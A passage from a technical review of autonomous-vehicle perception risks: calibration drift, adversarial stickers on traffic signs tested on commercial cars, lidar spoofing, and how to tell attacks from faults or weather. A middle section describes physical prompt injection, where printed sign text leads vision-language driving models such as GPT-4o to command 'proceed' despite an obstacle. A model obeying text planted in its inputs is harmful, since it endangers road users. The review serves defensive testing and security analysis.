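T = (θ_limit − θ_start − u) / r

where θ_limit is the largest acceptable error, θ_start the largest error allowed after calibration, u the uncertainty of the workshop's measurement and r the drift rate.

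To continue the invented example, suppose the limit is 0.5 degrees, a workshop may leave an error of up to 0.2 degrees, and its equipment is accurate to 0.05 degrees. The average car drifts by 0.05 degrees a year, but the fastest 1% drift by 0.1 degrees or more. At 0.1 degrees a year, the inspection interval is (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.05) / 0.1 = 2.5 years. Using the average rate would give an interval of five years, by which time the faster cars would have spent up to two and a half years in the dangerous range. Without any inspection, a car drifting at 0.1 degrees a year would take 7.5 years to get from 0.5 degrees to 1.25, where the monitor becomes reliable.

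Tightening the tolerance after calibration from 0.2 to 0.1 degrees would extend the interval to 3.5 years. Tesla's narrower factory range also leaves more room for later movement.

Good data on the drift rate r are hard to find. Narayanan and colleagues write that calibration can drift by 0.5 to 2 degrees "over time", citing papers from 2013 and 2019, but they don't give the period needed to calculate a rate. A sensor that drifts half a degree in one year would need much more frequent inspection than one that takes ten years to drift as far.

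An inspection interval also doesn't protect against sudden changes. A car that hits a kerb the day after its inspection could drive misaligned for 2.5 years. Workshops therefore need to recalibrate the sensors after relevant repairs and impacts, whatever the schedule. The Altec case shows how easily someone can forget to do this.

### Self-calibration while driving

Self-calibration could avoid much of this waiting. The software looks for features that two sensors both detect, such as the outline of a parked car, and calculates which alignment makes them match. It can do this on ordinary roads without a workshop or a calibration board.

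The best reported results are accurate enough to be useful. *BEVCALIB* (2025) reports rotation errors below 0.1 degrees and position errors of a few centimetres on KITTI recordings, with slightly larger errors on nuScenes. For comparison, the two-pixel limit in Abbaspour and colleagues' sample requirements corresponds to about 0.1 degrees for a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels.

Other results are much less accurate. *CalibSwitch* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) estimates the full alignment without a numerical starting value, with average errors on nuScenes of 5.884 degrees and 0.248 metres. If the whole angular error were yaw, an object 50 metres away would shift sideways by about five metres. Such an estimate may help after someone has remounted a sensor at an unknown angle, but applying it to a camera that is half a degree off would usually make the alignment worse.

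Zhang and colleagues' software therefore produces a new alignment estimate for every frame, but uses a second network to choose whether to adopt it or keep the old alignment. The network bases this choice on the quality of the current data, such as image sharpness and lidar coverage, and on whether recent estimates agree. In tests with lasting changes in alignment, it adopted 9.7% of the estimates, and the detector's mAP was 1.43 points higher than when the software adopted every one. The result supports selective updating, but the remaining errors were large by the standards of the drift test.

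Averages can also hide complete failures. *Native-Domain Cross-Attention for Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Calibration Under Large Initial Perturbations* (2026) tested its method on starting errors of up to 10 degrees and 50 cm. The method succeeded in 88% of cases by a looser criterion and 41% by a stricter one. These starting errors are far larger than normal drift, so the success rate in an ordinary car may be higher. A car also has to detect failed attempts, but *FGSCalib* acknowledges that its method cannot do this reliably without a reference measurement.

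Accepted errors can accumulate if each correction becomes the starting point for the next, so *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* checks a correction before the system reuses it. *RLCNet* discards outliers and smooths its estimates with a moving average. Smoothing reduces the influence of a bad frame, but it delays the response when a sensor is actually knocked out of place. Accuracy can also vary by axis of rotation. The estimator in *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* performed well for yaw but poorly for roll.

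Two sensors can agree and both be wrong. If a camera and a lidar share a roof bracket that turns by one degree, they stay aligned with each other, and a method that only compares them will find no error. *Agreement Is Not Accuracy* (2026) examines a related case, in which calibrating a lidar with a camera hides errors in the lidar's own vertical angles. To find these errors, the study used physical reference points for the sensors' positions and exchanged sensors across six units. A car on the road has no such reference points, but it can compare a sensor's apparent direction of travel with the car's actual motion.

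Self-calibration is therefore useful alongside inspections, but replacing them with it is risky. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by capping each correction and the total, and by requiring consistent evidence from several drives. The car should also record every change, because a correction that keeps growing may mean a bracket is coming loose.

The step-by-step test should then be repeated with self-calibration switched on, and with the error increasing slowly enough that each change is smaller than the normal variation between estimates. The test should also include correctly aligned cars. Self-calibration should make no correction to these cars, even on an empty motorway in heavy rain, where the sensors have little to match.

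## Altered traffic signs tried on commercial cars

An attacker looks for inputs that a model handles badly, whereas sensor drift occurs regardless of the model's weaknesses. Researchers have studied such attacks closely on traffic signs, which are in public and within anyone's reach. In early experiments, altered signs fooled research models in most camera images. When another team tried similar signs on four production cars, most of the signs had no effect, but one car missed two differently altered stop signs on every run.

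### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a neural network would classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had trained the network themselves on US road signs, and it classified 91% of ordinary test images correctly.

The researchers first photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They then filmed it with a smartphone mounted on a car as they drove towards it at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The stickers caused the intended error in all 15 photographs and in 84.8% of the frames from the moving car. For a second network, trained mostly on German signs, the figures were 80% and 87.5%.

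An image counted as a successful attack only if the network had correctly classified the unaltered sign from the same distance and angle. Without this control, a frame too blurred to read any sign would count as a successful attack.

The experiment favored the attacker because Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the network and cropped each image by hand, so the network had to name the sign but not find it. With partly random crops, the intended error occurred in 70% of images for the first network and 60% for the second. A car needs a detector, which both finds and names the sign, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their method could fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*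 (2019) then claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

### Why random noise is no substitute

A simple model shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the change. Suppose a detector computes a score w·x from d inputs, where x lists the pixel values and w their weights, and reports a stop sign if the score is high enough. Adding a change r to the image moves the score by

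w·r = ‖r‖ · ‖w‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between r and w, and ‖r‖ is the length of r. A change of length ε does the most damage when it points directly against w. The score then moves by ε‖w‖.

A random change is equally likely to point in any direction. Its squared cosines with d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and cos φ is typically about 1/√d in size. The score therefore moves by about ε‖w‖/√d. With a million inputs, √d is 1,000, so the chosen change moves the score about a thousand times as far as a random one of the same length.

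Running more random tests hardly helps. The most effective of a million random changes would move the score about five times as far as a typical one, but only 0.5% as far as the chosen change does.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the factor √d also holds approximately for nonlinear classifiers, which include real networks, if the boundary between two answers is flat enough. Their experiments with deep networks closely matched the prediction.

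Physical limits reduce an attacker's advantage over random noise. An attacker with a sticker can't set every pixel separately, because the sticker covers only part of the image, the camera blurs fine detail and a printer can't reproduce every colour. The same pattern also has to work from many distances and angles. These limits reduce m, the number of independent changes the attacker can make. Fawzi and colleagues show that an attacker limited to m randomly selected directions out of d needs a change √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. If d is a million and m is 10,000, the change must be ten times as large, and the advantage over random noise falls from 1,000 to √m, or 100. If m is 100, the advantage is 10.

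These figures are a rough guide, since attackers do not place stickers at random. They can regain some of the advantage by choosing a part of the sign to which the model is especially sensitive.

Physical tests also show that the pattern matters. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a person from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held blank paper, but did not find them at all when the paper carried the attack pattern. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested its adversarial patch on digital images, with grey, white and random-noise patches as controls. The adversarial patch lowered average precision the most.

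A random control also tests the success measure. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. A random patch had an "attack success rate" of 44.78% but a collision rate of 2.15%. A success rate this high for an unoptimised patch suggests that the measure also counts minor disturbances. Testers should therefore report how much larger the optimised patch's effect is than the random one's.

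### Four cars on the roof of a car park

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not say which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

Wang and colleagues tried to hide a stop sign and a 25 mph limit sign from the cars using three published methods, RP2 (by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE. The cars' software is secret, so they used a transfer attack, in which they designed each pattern against one of two public detectors and then tested whether it also worked on the cars.

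The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. On every run, all the cars displayed the unaltered signs they supported.

| Car and sign | Remembers signs it has seen | Attack set-ups that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
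| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 set-ups (6.67%) succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer attacks between research models. Those rates also did not reliably predict which attack would work on a car. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and fooled none of the cars, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and fooled one.

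The 6.67% figure applies to an attacker who picks a set-up at random. Someone who owns a C2 can try all six set-ups on its stop-sign function and keep one that works. The measure A(B) counts a combination of car and sign as failed if at least one change succeeds. By that measure, one of the five combinations failed, or 20%.

With only three runs per set-up, one that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues think further runs would be unlikely to give a different result, because the car has several chances to detect the sign on each approach and they saw no variation between runs. They also point out that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change.

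Their estimate that the results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023 is less convincing. They count all sales of the five brands, including the one they did not test, and assume that a brand's other models behave like the tested one.

### How a car's memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues discovered the memory in a separate experiment. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the location.

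To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment at which the car could detect it. A fake sign has to work only once. If the approach gives the car m chances, and the attack works at each with probability x, the success rates are

hidden sign: x^m

fake sign: 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 50% and m = 5, an attack that hides a sign succeeds in about 3% of approaches, and one that presents a fake sign succeeds in about 97%. A test that only averages over camera frames would give 50% for both.

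Wang and colleagues applied this idea to outdoor measurements with research detectors. They averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and over a range of times needed to memorise a sign.

| Hiding attack | What the attacker knows | Success averaged over distance | Success allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | The detector | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | The detector | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | The detector | 47.5% | 5.2% |
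| Mean of all three | Only other detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

The average is misleading. For example, FTE hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so a car that remembers signs it has seen would almost always detect the sign at that distance. The figure in the last row is an average over six target detectors. It is higher than the figures for RP2 and FTE with full knowledge, probably because some of the six are easier to fool.

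The memory also makes faking a sign easier than hiding one. With full knowledge of the detector, SIB's frame-by-frame success rate was about three times as high for hiding a sign as for faking one. When memory is taken into account, hiding succeeds in 45.1% of approaches and faking in 87.6%. Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on the four cars, so their low success rate on real cars does not cover faking, the easier attack according to their own analysis.

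The paper calls the memory "one potential major factor" in the cars' resistance. That caution is warranted, because C1 resisted all six set-ups without such a memory, and C2, the only car fooled, has one. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones must explain at least part of the result.

The formula also treats the chances as independent, which they may not be. A pattern might hide the sign for the whole approach on cloudy days and never in sunshine. If half the days are cloudy, x averages 50%, but the sign stays hidden in half of all approaches, not the 3% the formula gives.

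Speed also affects whether an attack can hide a sign from a car that remembers signs it has detected. The car covers the last 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 5 mph and about 3.2 seconds at 35 mph. If it had one chance to detect the sign each second, and the attack worked 90% of the time, the sign would stay hidden in about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph. The cars on the roof had to be driven slowly for safety, which favoured those with this kind of memory.

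### Newer tests, and models that read signs

More recent physical tests mostly use research models and test vehicles. For *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers printed altered signs and photographed them from several distances and angles. The attacks succeeded less often at longer distances, but the signs were printed on A4 paper. A 21 cm print at 5 metres appears as large as a 76 cm stop sign at 18 metres, so the test distances do not apply directly to full-size road signs.

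*Beyond Crash* (2026) measures steering, which is closer to what matters on the road than a detector's output. The test vehicle was programmed to drive straight while a phone screen showed it a sequence of patterns. Its steering changed with each pattern, and it completed the attacker's full sequence in both test environments.

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. These models can read signs that their developers never anticipated, which is useful at roadworks, but they may also treat the words on a sign as an instruction.

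Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed signs with misleading text in street images and tested them with DriveLM, a framework that asks a model a series of questions about the scene before it selects an action. They counted how often the model gave the command the attacker wanted. On images they had not used to design the signs, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 2.08% without a sign to 81.92% with one. For InternVL, an open model, it rose from 33.08% to 51.25%. InternVL often gave that command without a sign, so the 51.25% alone would greatly exaggerate the sign's effect.

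The researchers also used a small robot car with a second robot blocking its path, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.28% of cases without a sign, 87.76% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 92.50% with the sign beside it. InternVL's figures were 17.40%, 54.29% and 42.14%. In one answer, GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision but still followed the sign. The control had no sign, so the test can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of having a sign in view. A control with a neutral sign of the same size would have separated the two effects.

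*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks using printed text succeeded more than 80% of the time against another camera-equipped ground vehicle, with varying distance, lighting and motion blur.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a model on edited street scenes. An advert made the model turn right, but it also drove on past a "Road Closed" sign. Telling it to ignore all text would therefore not fix both errors. A test needs both misleading and genuine text, with separate counts of commands the model wrongly followed and signs it wrongly ignored.

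### What an attack test has to specify

The results above vary so widely partly because the attackers had different advantages. A success rate means little unless the tester states them.

An attacker may have the complete model, may only be able to send it images and see its answers, or may have to work with a different model. For SIB, the memory-adjusted success rate falls from 45.1% with the complete model to 12.4% with a different one. Knowing the exact camera view also matters. In a drone-landing test by Burbano and colleagues, signs designed for a single view worked on 84.35% of those views but only 48.44% of new images. Signs designed for many views worked on 72.75% of those views and 71.38% of new images.

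A carmaker should use its full knowledge of its own model in testing, even if it keeps the software secret. Eykholt and colleagues warn that an attacker could obtain a close approximation of the model by reverse engineering. Transfer tests can then show how much protection secrecy currently adds.

The tester should state the attacker's budget, including the size and position of the change, how conspicuous it may be, and how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Off the Rails*, a planner called GTRS-Dense lost at most 3.3% of its driving score across all recordings when the attacker could only add a patch, but it did substantially worse when the attacker could alter the image data directly. A good result with the patch would be misleading if reported without the budget. Vassilev and colleagues tested simulated stop signs with graffiti and patches taken from earlier publications. Their results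 therefore measure the effect of those designs, and a patch of the same size designed for their five detectors could be more damaging.

Suppose a developer adds a filter that removes stickers from the image, and the success rate of the old stickers drops from 80% to 5%. If the testers then search for new stickers with the filter in place and reach 60%, the safety case should use the 60%, because a real attacker can also adapt. The crop test by Eykholt and colleagues shows how much a small change in processing can affect a fixed attack, since the rate of the intended error fell even though they had not designed the crop as a defence.

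Because a car keeps a detected sign in memory, a defence against hidden signs needs to restore detection only once per approach, while a defence against fake signs has to work at every moment.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail had no effect on the complete driving system. Wang and colleagues looked beyond the detector to what the car displayed, but they did not measure whether a car failed to stop or drove too fast. A complete test would record the share of frames with an error, the output of the sign-recognition function and the car's movement. It would also repeat the runs with a clean sign and with a sign carrying a random sticker.

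Vehicle-level results need large samples too. On one recorded drive in *Off the Rails*, the patch raised the collision rate of the planner GTRS-Dense from 16.7% to 33.3%. All the collision rates given for that drive are multiples of one twelfth, so the increase may be from two collisions to four. Across all recordings, GTRS-Dense's collision rate with a patch was at most 3.7%. Another planner, DiffusionDrive, did worse across the full set, where its rate of coming dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

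### How much this matters on the road

There are good reasons to doubt the threat from altered signs. Few people are publicly known to have used one against real traffic, and all the results above come from researchers. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can remove or cover the stop sign, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and endangers human drivers as well. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, adds that a self-driving car that misses an obscured stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake.

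That last argument works better for stop signs than for speed limits. If a car misses a 25 mph sign outside a school, there may be no crossing vehicle to make it slow down. A stored map can supply the limit on a permanent sign, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that maps may not include temporary signs, such as those near construction zones or on school buses.

Simple sabotage is also easier to notice. Drivers report a missing stop sign, and the road authority replaces it. People can still read a sign altered with what looks like ordinary graffiti, so it may stay in place for months. The alteration costs little more than the paper and ink.

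The stronger reason for concern is repeatability, as with the pattern painted on a wall in the fog example. If 50 cars of a vulnerable model pass a junction each day, a pattern that works every time causes 1,500 misses a month. An ordinary sign missed once in 10,000 encounters would cause 0.15 on average. Because the cars share software, one update can protect the whole fleet, but only after someone has discovered and reported the pattern. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the makers of all four cars.

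For cars with a supervising driver, the evidence supports giving hidden signs a fairly low priority. They still belong in the threat analysis that ISO/SAE 21434 requires, because C2 missed the stop sign on all six runs with the two successful patterns. Fake signs deserve a higher priority until someone has tested them on a comparable range of cars.

The danger from models that read text is harder to judge. Ismail considers them the more alarming case, though not necessarily a danger to existing vehicles yet. Burbano and colleagues did not test a commercial car, but their robot experiment weakens the argument about cross traffic, since GPT-4o recognised the obstacle but issued a command to proceed anyway. A separate emergency brake that takes no commands from the language model could still stop the car. Developers should therefore test such a system with the brake on, to measure the danger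 on the road, and with it off, to find out how often the car would depend on it.

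## Lidar spoofing, and telling an attack from a fault or bad weather

In lidar spoofing, an attacker sends laser light into a lidar so that it measures wrong distances. The scene itself stays unchanged, unlike when an attacker alters a sign. The resulting data can resemble data from a defective sensor or from bad weather, which raises the questions of how a car or its operator could tell these causes apart and how much it matters whether they can.

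### How false pulses add and remove points

A lidar calculates the distance d to an object from the delay t between a laser pulse and its reflection:

d = c·t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A delay of 100 nanoseconds corresponds to 15 metres. If the lidar mistakes an attacker's pulse for the reflection, it records the wrong delay. The point stays on the line along which the lidar fired, but moves closer or farther away. With enough false points, an attacker can imitate a car that isn't there (injection), or scatter the points of a real car until the detector no longer recognises it (removal).

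To inject a chosen shape, an attacker must predict when the lidar will fire, since a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. Many newer lidars vary their timing at random, and some send pulses in a pattern that they check on return, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, so any protection against attackers is a side effect. An attacker can also flood the sensor with pulses without predicting its timing. This scatters points at random distances, which is often enough for removal.

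### Nine lidars in the laboratory

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine lidar models, six of them from the newer generation. Earlier work had concentrated on one older model, the Velodyne VLP-16, and had assumed that attackers could inject any shape they chose. The researchers were able to do this on the VLP-16, with more than 6,000 false points compared with about 200 in earlier injection studies, but not on any of the other six lidars in their injection comparison.

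They then used the measured errors to simulate a false car at 15 distances. Without timing randomisation, five detectors trained on KITTI reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With randomisation, their average rates fell to between 16% and 34%.

The training data made an even larger difference. The PointPillars detector still reported the false car every time when trained on nuScenes, but only 16% of the time when trained on Waymo data. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps it detect real cars that are mostly hidden but also makes it easy to fool. In the removal tests, the nuScenes version was more robust. A developer could therefore make either version look better by reporting only one kind of attack.

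The researchers also tested removal attacks in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open driving software. The car approached another car at 40 km/h, and the simulated attack began at a set distance. The table gives the number of collisions in ten runs when the attacker floods the sensor.

| Simulated lidar | Attack begins at 10 m | At 15 m | At 18 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (older) | 0 | 6 | 10 |
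| VLP-32c (older) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Helios (timing randomisation) | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| XT32 (pulse fingerprinting) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There were no collisions in the XT32's 70 attacked runs, which covered seven starting distances. The attack could still hide the car from a detector in up to 32% of cases, but probably not consistently enough for the tracking software to lose it.

### Tests on moving vehicles

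Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested lidar spoofing on a private road. They aimed a roadside device at the lidar of a car approaching at up to 60 km/h from about 110 metres away, to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. On a lidar with timing randomisation, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, which the paper gives as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. Without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian 76% to 100% of the time over the same range.

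A second test, on a lidar with pulse fingerprinting, shows why these figures need a control. At 60 km/h and a distance of 20 to 30 metres, the attack's reported success rate was 50%, but the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that distance without any attack. If success means a miss, the attack made no measurable difference there. At 50 to 70 metres, the attack reduced detection from 100% to zero.

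The researchers also attacked a small driverless vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped seven metres short of an inflatable dummy car, but under attack, in a test limited to 5 km/h, it drove into the dummy. In another run, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there while the attack continued. False points can affect a vehicle's braking, but this vehicle had an older lidar and found objects by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

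Spoofing can also disturb a vehicle's estimate of its own position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) inject moving patterns that cause errors in software that locates a vehicle by matching lidar scans. Their defence compares the scan-matching result with movement measured by inertial sensors, which register acceleration and rotation and so aren't affected by laser light aimed at the lidar. They report that the comparison detects spoofing accurately and reduces the position error.

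### Evidence that separates the causes

Flooding a lidar with pulses leaves a random scatter of points, which Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues say rarely occurs in normal operation. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones using the point cloud alone. Both claims can be true if a monitor can detect a scrambled area without identifying which of its points are real.

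Even a scrambled area does not prove an attack, because other lidars nearby can also cause false points. Some attacks instead leave an empty area by moving points so close that the lidar discards them, but a blocked or defective lidar leaves one too. An investigator therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Weather or ordinary scene | Sensor drift or fault | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
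| Onset and duration | Often gradual, lasts minutes or hours | Drift takes months, a fault can be sudden and lasting | Sudden, ends when the car leaves the attacker's range |
| Other sensors | Several often get worse together | One sensor disagrees in many different scenes | One sensor disagrees at a particular place |
| Recurrence | Many cars in one area | One car, wherever it goes | Several cars at one place |
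| Physical plausibility | Range falls in line with visibility | Constant offset, frozen or missing data | Objects appear suddenly or jump about |
| Self-test | Usually passes | May reveal a fault, often misses drift | Usually passes afterwards |

These patterns have exceptions. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures. Like an attack, such a fault can start suddenly, stop by itself and leave a lidar that passes its self-test in the workshop. But it recurs in the same car at those temperatures, wherever the car is. A glass façade could disturb every passing lidar without any attacker, but it would still be there the next day.

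Physically implausible motion can be a strong clue to an attack. On the VLP-16, the whole injected shape shifted by about 35 cm between frames. A parked car doesn't move like this, and a timing fault inside the lidar would probably move the rest of the scene too. But better spoofing equipment could reduce the jitter. Earlier defences assumed that attackers could not inject a complete and accurate car, but Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues showed that this no longer holds for the VLP-16.

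Comparing two lidars may not help much because, according to Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, a car's lidars usually cover different areas. Comparing a lidar with a camera or radar is more useful, but a disagreement shows only that at least one sensor is wrong, not why.

The car also has little time, since at 60 km/h a car 70 metres from a pedestrian will be 20 metres away in three seconds. It can compare its sensors' readings in that time, but it can't wait to see whether the problem recurs tomorrow or affects other cars. The car has to slow down first, and the operator can look for the cause later in data from the whole fleet.

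A test of software that attributes abnormal lidar data to an attack, a fault or bad weather needs to include all three causes and count how often the software confuses them. The rates below are invented.

| True cause | Software reports weather | Software reports a fault | Software reports an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Fault | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| Attack | 5% | 15% | 80% |

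Suppose a fleet records 100,000 disturbances, of which 98,990 are due to weather, 1,000 to faults and 10 to attacks. The software would report about 1,018 attacks, of which only eight would be real. Requiring a second report from the same place would remove many isolated false alarms, but a fog bank could trigger false alarms in dozens of cars at once. The operator would therefore also need to check whether the camera images got worse at the same time.

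### Dirt, graffiti, torches and tampering

Dirt on a lens can belong to any of three categories. A film that builds up over weeks changes the sensor's optics and stays with the car from scene to scene, so it is sensor drift. A splash of mud can change the optics within a second and is closer to a sensor fault, although no component has broken. If someone smears the lens to make the car stop, the dirt is an adversarial perturbation. An obstruction can also do more than blur part of the image. Nascimento and colleagues show a case in which an insect landed on a rear camera and the software built a surround view with a giant fly in it.

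*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by root cause into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. The environmental group covers outside phenomena that interfere with the signal, which could include mud, fog and an attacker's laser. A tester would still need to separate these three, because they differ in how often they occur and how long they last.

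Graffiti sprayed on a sign for fun is input variance, but if someone else notices that it fools cars and copies it onto other signs for that reason, the copies are adversarial.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes attacks that change the environment from those that interfere with a sensor. Shining a torch at a camera to disturb the car belongs to the second group, whereas light from a cyclist's lamp is input variance. Dazzling a camera requires no knowledge of the model, and the image may be no worse than one taken in low sun. Ordinary glare tests therefore give a fairly good indication of a torch's effect, but not of how often someone will use one.

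Deliberate miscalibration is the hardest case to recognise because it would look like drift. Someone could turn a sensor on its bracket or change the stored calibration values. The curve R(θ) from a drift test still describes the consequences, but the attacker chooses θ. Ordinary drift may take years to become large enough to harm detection, while an attacker could cause the same error in minutes with a spanner and keep it too small to trigger an alert reliably.

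### The case for testing effects

Such cases are one reason to test the effect of a missed object, whatever the cause. If a crossing car is missing from the planning software's input, the danger is the same whether fog, a broken lidar or a laser hid it. A test of the effect could cover all three, as well as causes that nobody has discovered yet.

Nascimento and colleagues alter the information that passes from perception to vehicle control, without simulating any particular sensor fault. Their simulated car has to cross a junction without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approach from the side. They analyse 18,356 runs, 9,661 of them with error injection.

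Switching it on roughly tripled the odds of a collision (odds ratio 3.09). Collisions occurred in about 1% of the normal runs, so this means a collision in 3% to 4% of runs with it on. The table gives the odds ratio for each effect.

| Injected effect | Odds of a collision compared with normal runs |
|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blind | 4.92 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
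| A vehicle appears that isn't there | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The ranking helps a developer decide what to fix first. The results also suggest a limit on delay for this set-up, since a delay of about 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, while 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision.

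The effect sizes are harder to interpret because many runs with injection switched on contained no error. In half the test conditions, the software decided once per run whether to inject an error, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. On average, about 82% of these runs would have had no injected error. The odds ratios therefore probably understate the danger of an error that is present.

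This also casts doubt on the paper's second measure, the smallest distance between the car and the nearest crossing vehicle. In the same half of the conditions, this distance averaged 1.73 metres less than the normal 8.62 metres. If only 18% of the runs contained an error, the distance in those runs would have had to shrink by about 9.5 metres, which is impossible because it is more than the normal distance. Something else apparently differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results are more credible because they follow the error probability, with no significant increase at 1% or 5% and an odds ratio of 8.53 at 50%.

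Nascimento and colleagues say their numbers apply only to the one junction and simplified control software they used, and they recommend that future studies count how many errors actually occurred. They expect the method to work for other vehicles, which seems reasonable.

### What the cause still decides

The effect determines what the car should do in the next few seconds, but a risk estimate also depends on the cause. For an effect e, such as an undetected vehicle, the collision risk is the sum over all causes k of

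(how often k occurs) × (chance that k produces e) × (chance that e leads to a collision, given k).

Effect injection estimates only the last factor and assumes that the cause no longer matters once the effect is known. The junction experiment gives reasons to doubt this assumption. For missed or phantom vehicles, the odds ratio was 6.09 when the error involved the first crossing car and 0.24 when it involved the third. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right gave an odds ratio of 7.23, while rotating them equally far to the left had no significant effect. A random fault would produce a mixture of harmless and dangerous errors, whereas an attacker who understood the junction would target the first car or rotate the positions to the right.

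The cause also determines the response. A car should slow down in fog, while a muddy sensor needs cleaning and a tilted one needs recalibration. A workshop that mistakes spoofing for a fault may replace a working lidar and leave the car just as vulnerable. Even knowing that the lidar is under attack may not be enough to choose a defence. According to *SoK* (2022), a review of sensor spoofing, attackers can create the same false points with a laser, a specially shaped object or an ordinary object in the right place. Timing randomisation helps only against the laser.

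Who needs to be told about a failure also depends on its cause. A defect in a whole series of cars may lead to a recall, as with Tesla's misaligned cameras. A new attack also concerns other companies that use similar lidars, and Sato, Suzuki and colleagues informed several makers of automated cars before publishing theirs. An operator who records both defects and attacks only as "object not detected" won't know whom to tell.

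Tests by cause, run in fog or under attack, measure how often objects disappear and for how long. Tests by effect can then inject those disappearances to show how the car responds. Roberts (2025), in *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*, studies this connection by combining safety and security tests and tracing how sensor attacks spread through the driving software.

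Finally, the cause affects how long a test result remains valid. In the 2023 paper, the XT32's pulse fingerprinting prevented a collision in all 70 attacked runs. By 2025 the researchers had adapted their attack, which removed 96% of the XT32's points in a 20-degree sector and hid a real car 12 metres away in 98% of measurements over 15 seconds. A 2023 fog test of the same lidar and software would still be valid, because fog doesn't adapt to the sensor.

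## What UN rules, ISO standards and EU law require for each source

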